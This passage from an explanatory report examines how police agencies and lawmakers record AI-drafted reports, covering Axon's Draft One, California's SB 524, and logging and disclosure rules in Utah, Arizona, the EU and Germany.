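California already requires police departments to keep part of such a record when officers write reports with AI. A police report describes what happened and doesn't propose options, but prosecutors rely on it when deciding on charges, and judges rely on it when deciding whether to hold someone in jail. An AI system that writes the first draft can influence those decisions, much as the chatbot influenced the memo on Mill Street.

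### Draft One and its missing drafts

The most popular tool for this is Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), it works as follows:

1. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest.
2. Draft One reads a transcript of the audio and suggests details to add. The officer can type or dictate notes.
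3. Draft One writes a narrative of about 200 to 800 words, with bracketed placeholders where information is missing.
4. The officer discards the draft or inserts it into the report, edits it, and signs a statement that they have reviewed it.

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and public records from police agencies. It found that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. Officers who used another company's records software copied the text into it, and the draft disappeared when they closed the Draft One window. If a report said that a suspect "made a threatening gesture", nobody could check afterwards whether the officer or the AI had written it.

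Axon did not dispute this when talking to police. One of its product managers told a roundtable that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices. Another Axon manager argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, has two authors. Axon's comparison is reasonable for an officer's own revisions, but the first AI draft is the only version that shows what the AI contributed.

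Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a program in which a language model compares each Draft One draft with the report the officer submitted, removes personal information and summarizes the edits. Axon may keep the summaries for up to seven years, and agencies can withdraw from the program. Axon could therefore learn what officers typically add or correct, but a police chief couldn't look up what one officer had changed in a particular report.

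EFF also found that many agencies couldn't count their AI-assisted reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for "draft one". Calculating the share of reports drafted with AI would also require the total number of reports. Counting has since become easier with a usage report, described in the 2026 guide, that covers all of an agency's officers. The usage report is also more reliable than a keyword search, because officers can delete an automatic disclosure from the text but not from the audit trail.

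### How California narrowed its law

State senator Jesse Arreguín introduced SB 524 on February 20, 2025. In its original form, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB524* (2025) would have preserved much of what an analyst of edits needs. The legislature amended the bill several times before the governor approved it on October 10, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). The enacted text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires much less:

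| Record | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in the report that AI helped write it | Yes | Yes |
| First AI draft | Yes | Yes |
| Later drafts, and all changes to the AI draft | Yes | No |
| Who used the AI system | Yes | Yes |
| Who made changes | Yes | No |
| Footage used | Yes | Yes |
| Notes the officer gave the AI system | No | No |

Agencies must keep the first draft and the audit trail as long as they keep the official report. The officer must sign the report to verify that its facts are correct, and the AI draft doesn't count as the officer's statement.

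Some summaries of SB 524 list requirements that are not in the enacted text. *SB 524 creates recordkeeping requirements for AI assisted police reports*, by the law firm LCW, states that agencies must retain all drafts and log who made edits. Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing* also lists the person who edited the report among the required records. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026), a guide for police leaders, correctly refers to the initial draft.

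The error may come from the bill's paperwork. *SB 524* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists two items in its summary of the audit trail, the user and the footage. But the amendment text reprinted in the same document still includes a third, "The person who made any changes to a report." A department that mistakenly followed the three-item version would only keep more than it had to, but a researcher who relied on it might plan a study around edit logs that many departments don't have.

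The Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), which represents police officers, told the committee that keeping drafts and audit trails under the bill would be expensive, and that honest mistakes in the records could look like misconduct. After the governor signed a narrower version, PORAC's president welcomed it in KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, saying the original would have placed a "significant administrative burden" on short-staffed forces.

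The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, claimed that Draft One could already do everything the bill required with a change of settings. This conflicts with EFF's finding that the software didn't save the first draft. But the association was probably right that storage would not be a big obstacle. A 500-word draft takes up about 3 kilobytes, so 10,000 would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the footage they came from. Finding the drafts, reviewing them and handing them to lawyers would take more work.

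### What a first draft and a final report can show

Suppose an analyst has the records that California requires, along with a count of all the reports an agency wrote:

| Measure | Can the analyst compute it? |
|---|---|
| AI-drafted share of reports | Yes |
| Edit distance from first draft to final report | Yes |
| Share of reports with a substantive edit | Yes, by reading both versions |
| Who made each edit | No |
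| First-option acceptance rate | No |
| How often the AI draft displaced what the officer would have written | No |

The analyst can't compute a first-option acceptance rate because the officer sees only one draft at a time. The closest substitute would be the share of drafts that officers use, but Axon's logs record only requests for drafts and signed acknowledgments. If an agency logged 100 requests and 80 acknowledgments, the other 20 requests could have produced drafts that officers abandoned, or early versions of reports that they later signed.

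If a law like SB 524 applied to the invented transport department, the Mill Street file would contain the chatbot's draft, the adopted text and the planner's name. An analyst could calculate the edit distance between the two texts, but couldn't tell the director's edit from the lawyer's. Depending on what the department treated as the first draft, the file might also include the chatbot's original list of seven options. It still wouldn't include the planner's traffic ban, the order of the memo or her reasons for cutting four options.

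People could disagree even about what counts as a "first draft". The law defines it as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". Axon's guide describes the saved draft as the version that officers review before inserting it. Draft One lets officers ask for a shorter or longer version, or add details and try again, before they insert anything. If an officer rejects one version and inserts the next, the first draft as the law defines it could differ from the saved draft, and each would give a different edit distance.

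A more serious gap is that Draft One doesn't store the notes officers type or dictate before it writes a draft. The audit trail shows only that an officer provided some. Suppose an officer types "driver smelled of alcohol, swaying" and Draft One turns this into a full sentence. An analyst who sees only the saved draft would wrongly attribute the observation to the AI. Without the notes, the analyst can't check the prompt as Jo and Raghavan's rule requires. Agencies can also let officers generate reports without footage, which makes the notes the only source.

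### Requiring officers to edit

As a safeguard, Draft One lets an agency require officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in a draft before submitting it, or only warn them if they change fewer. Moving words, deleting them and filling in placeholders all count as changes.

Police in Warren, Michigan, began a 60-day trial of Draft One in August 2026. According to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, they have to write only 10% of each narrative. If this refers to Axon's setting, they may not have to write even that much, because an officer could reach 10% of a 400-word draft by moving a 40-word paragraph, much as the judge in Harris County rearranged the prosecutors' findings.

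Another setting inserts absurd sentences that officers must remove, such as one about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels. Removing them doesn't count toward the editing requirement. These sentences make it harder to submit a report without looking at it, but an officer who skims the text could notice the absurd sentence and still miss a wrong date. The flawed suggestions in Tao and colleagues' experiment were a better test of careful reading because they were plausible. Axon also told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

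### How agencies and Axon have responded

When the governor signed SB 524, EFF pointed out that Axon would have to change Draft One, officers would have to save the first drafts themselves, or departments would have to stop using the product.

Axon changed the product to store the original draft. Its May 2026 guide describes the feature, which was announced for December 2025. Administrators can download the drafts as plain text and search them by officer or footage. The software saves the AI's text before adding headers, footers or absurd sentences, so these don't distort a comparison with the final report. It doesn't save the versions an officer produces while editing.

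Axon's feature for saving drafts is off by default. Axon says this prevents agencies from storing drafts before they have updated their policies. But California requires departments to keep each draft as long as the report, so a department there could break the law by leaving the feature off. Another setting deletes each draft when the agency deletes the footage behind it. Axon warns agencies that keep reports longer than footage not to use this setting.

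The guide describes what agencies can do with the software, which is weaker evidence than a count of those that have turned retention on. Departments reacted differently to the law. Fresno's police told KVPR in October 2025 that they already had the disclosures and the audit trail, and were working with Axon on how to store first drafts. San Diego's police department ordered officers in December 2025 not to use AI tools it hadn't authorized. It hadn't authorized any for writing reports, so if officers comply, none of their reports are drafted with AI.

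### Rules in other states

Utah requires police to disclose when they have used generative AI in a report and to certify that the author has checked it, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*. California's law also requires departments to keep the first draft, according to EFF's review of the two laws. An analyst could use Utah's disclosures to compute the share of reports that involved AI, but not how much officers changed the AI drafts.

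Prosecutors in some places have set stricter rules. In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police that they would not accept narratives written with AI. Connecticut's chief state's attorney confirmed in 2026 that prosecutors there had imposed a moratorium on AI programs that draft criminal reports. Bans like these remove the need for drafts and logs, as long as officers don't use AI secretly.

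An Arizona case shows why disclosure alone may not satisfy a court. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that Maricopa County court commissioner Daniel Fenzel released a drunk-driving suspect in 2026 after reading a police report written with Truleo, a competitor of Draft One. The police report stated that AI had assisted and that all the facts came from the officer's account. But the file didn't include that account, and Fenzel wrote that he couldn't "meaningfully weigh" whether the officer or the AI had written the allegations.

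In the other case, police in Gilbert used Draft One to report a domestic disturbance in November 2026. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge because the narrative contained too little evidence of a threat, not because AI had helped write it. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he knew little about how much the AI had contributed. Gilbert's police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised such concerns, so his view may be unusual.

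If the first draft had been saved, Fenzel could have answered part of his question by comparing it with the final report. In the Truleo case, he would also have needed the officer's original account, but California's law doesn't explicitly require agencies to keep notes or dictation.

The county's prosecutors suggested a longer disclosure instead. In their draft wording, the officer states that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organization, formatting and clarity, and that the officer provided all the facts. This could be accurate for an officer who pastes a finished report into a chatbot to correct the grammar. But Draft One selects facts from the recording, so an officer who used this wording without thinking in a typical Draft One report would create a false record of the AI's role.

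### Who can see the drafts

An agency may keep a draft without letting the public see it. Police1 notes that drafts, prompts and audit logs could become relevant in criminal cases, civil lawsuits and public-records requests. A draft matters most to a defendant if it contains something favorable that the final report leaves out. For example, the officer might have deleted a line in the AI draft where a witness said the suspect had stepped back.

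Public-records laws often exempt unfinished work from disclosure. California's exempts preliminary drafts that an agency doesn't retain in the ordinary course of business, if the public interest in withholding them clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. This exemption is harder to claim when a law requires the agency to retain the draft. But California police can also withhold investigative records under a separate exemption, so a defendant is more likely than a journalist to see the first draft of a police report.

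Chats about other government decisions are even less likely to be kept or released. The US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold many internal drafts and recommendations written before a decision. US National Archives rules also let agencies destroy many working files once the final record is complete, unless the files document significant policy decisions. A chat in which an AI system suggested the adopted option could easily look like a routine working file.

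The invented transport department could lose its Mill Street chat this way without breaking any rule, because its staff would see the signed decision as the record and the chat as disposable. A department that wants to compute the indicators should therefore state in its retention schedule that chats and dropped options are part of the decision file. Releasing them is a separate choice, though the release of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts in Britain shows that officials can't count on every request for such records to fail.

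### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The company that provides such a system and the organization that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The high-risk category includes certain uses in policing, migration, the courts and public benefits. In 2026 the EU delayed the duties, which now take effect on December 2, 2027 for these uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

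These logs are meant to help people detect risks and monitor how a system operates. The act doesn't generally require them to contain the prompt, the drafts or the text that people adopted. A log that shows only when a system ran and what errors occurred could meet the requirement, but it would not be enough to compute any of the three indicators.

A chatbot that drafts options for a city's streets would probably not be high-risk. Even for the listed uses, the act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment or improve something a person has already finished, as long as they don't profile people. Agenda control happens during preparation, so the exemption could cover some of the systems that most influence which options people see, though it makes sense if the concern is a machine that makes decisions by itself.

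The six-month minimum is also short. Some of the invented department's logs would expire before its first annual count. The department could also delete the record of who proposed the twelve-month trial on Mill Street while the trial was still running.

### Germany's executive footprint

A rule about lobbyists may be a better model for disclosing AI drafting than a rule about machine logs. Since June 2024, the German federal ministries' joint rules of procedure have required draft laws to include an *executive footprint*, a statement in the explanatory memorandum of how far lobbyists, and third parties commissioned by the government, contributed substantially to the content.

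The rule as written doesn't require a ministry to disclose its use of a chatbot, because a chatbot is neither a lobbyist nor a commissioned third party. If a ministry paid a law firm to draft a clause, the memorandum should mention the firm, whether or not its lawyers used AI, but the footprint could be blank if a civil servant had a chatbot draft the same clause.

Extending the rule would take one more sentence in each memorandum. A useful entry would name the system and the provisions it drafted, and state whether the system suggested the approach or only the wording. The entry for Mill Street could read, "A chatbot proposed and drafted the bus lane, the director added the time limit, and a lawyer added the clause on deliveries." Anyone could use such entries to calculate the share of bills with AI-drafted provisions, but not to compute edit distances or find out which alternatives the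 ministry had dropped.

The German rule's main weakness is the word "substantially", because the ministry that wrote the bill also decides which contributions were substantial. An official who rewrote a lobbyist's paragraph might honestly conclude that the lobbyist's contribution was minor, and officials could reason the same way about a chatbot's. A blank entry could mean either that nobody outside the ministry contributed or that nobody filled it in. Requiring an explicit "none" would at least make a false statement easier to identify.

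Outsiders can partly check the footprint where lobbyists are concerned. Germany's lobby register requires registered interest groups to upload their main written submissions on specific legislation, so a journalist could compare those texts with a bill, much as researchers matched American state bills to model legislation. No public register records what chatbots wrote for a ministry, so if the ministry deletes its chats, outsiders can't check its statement about AI at all.
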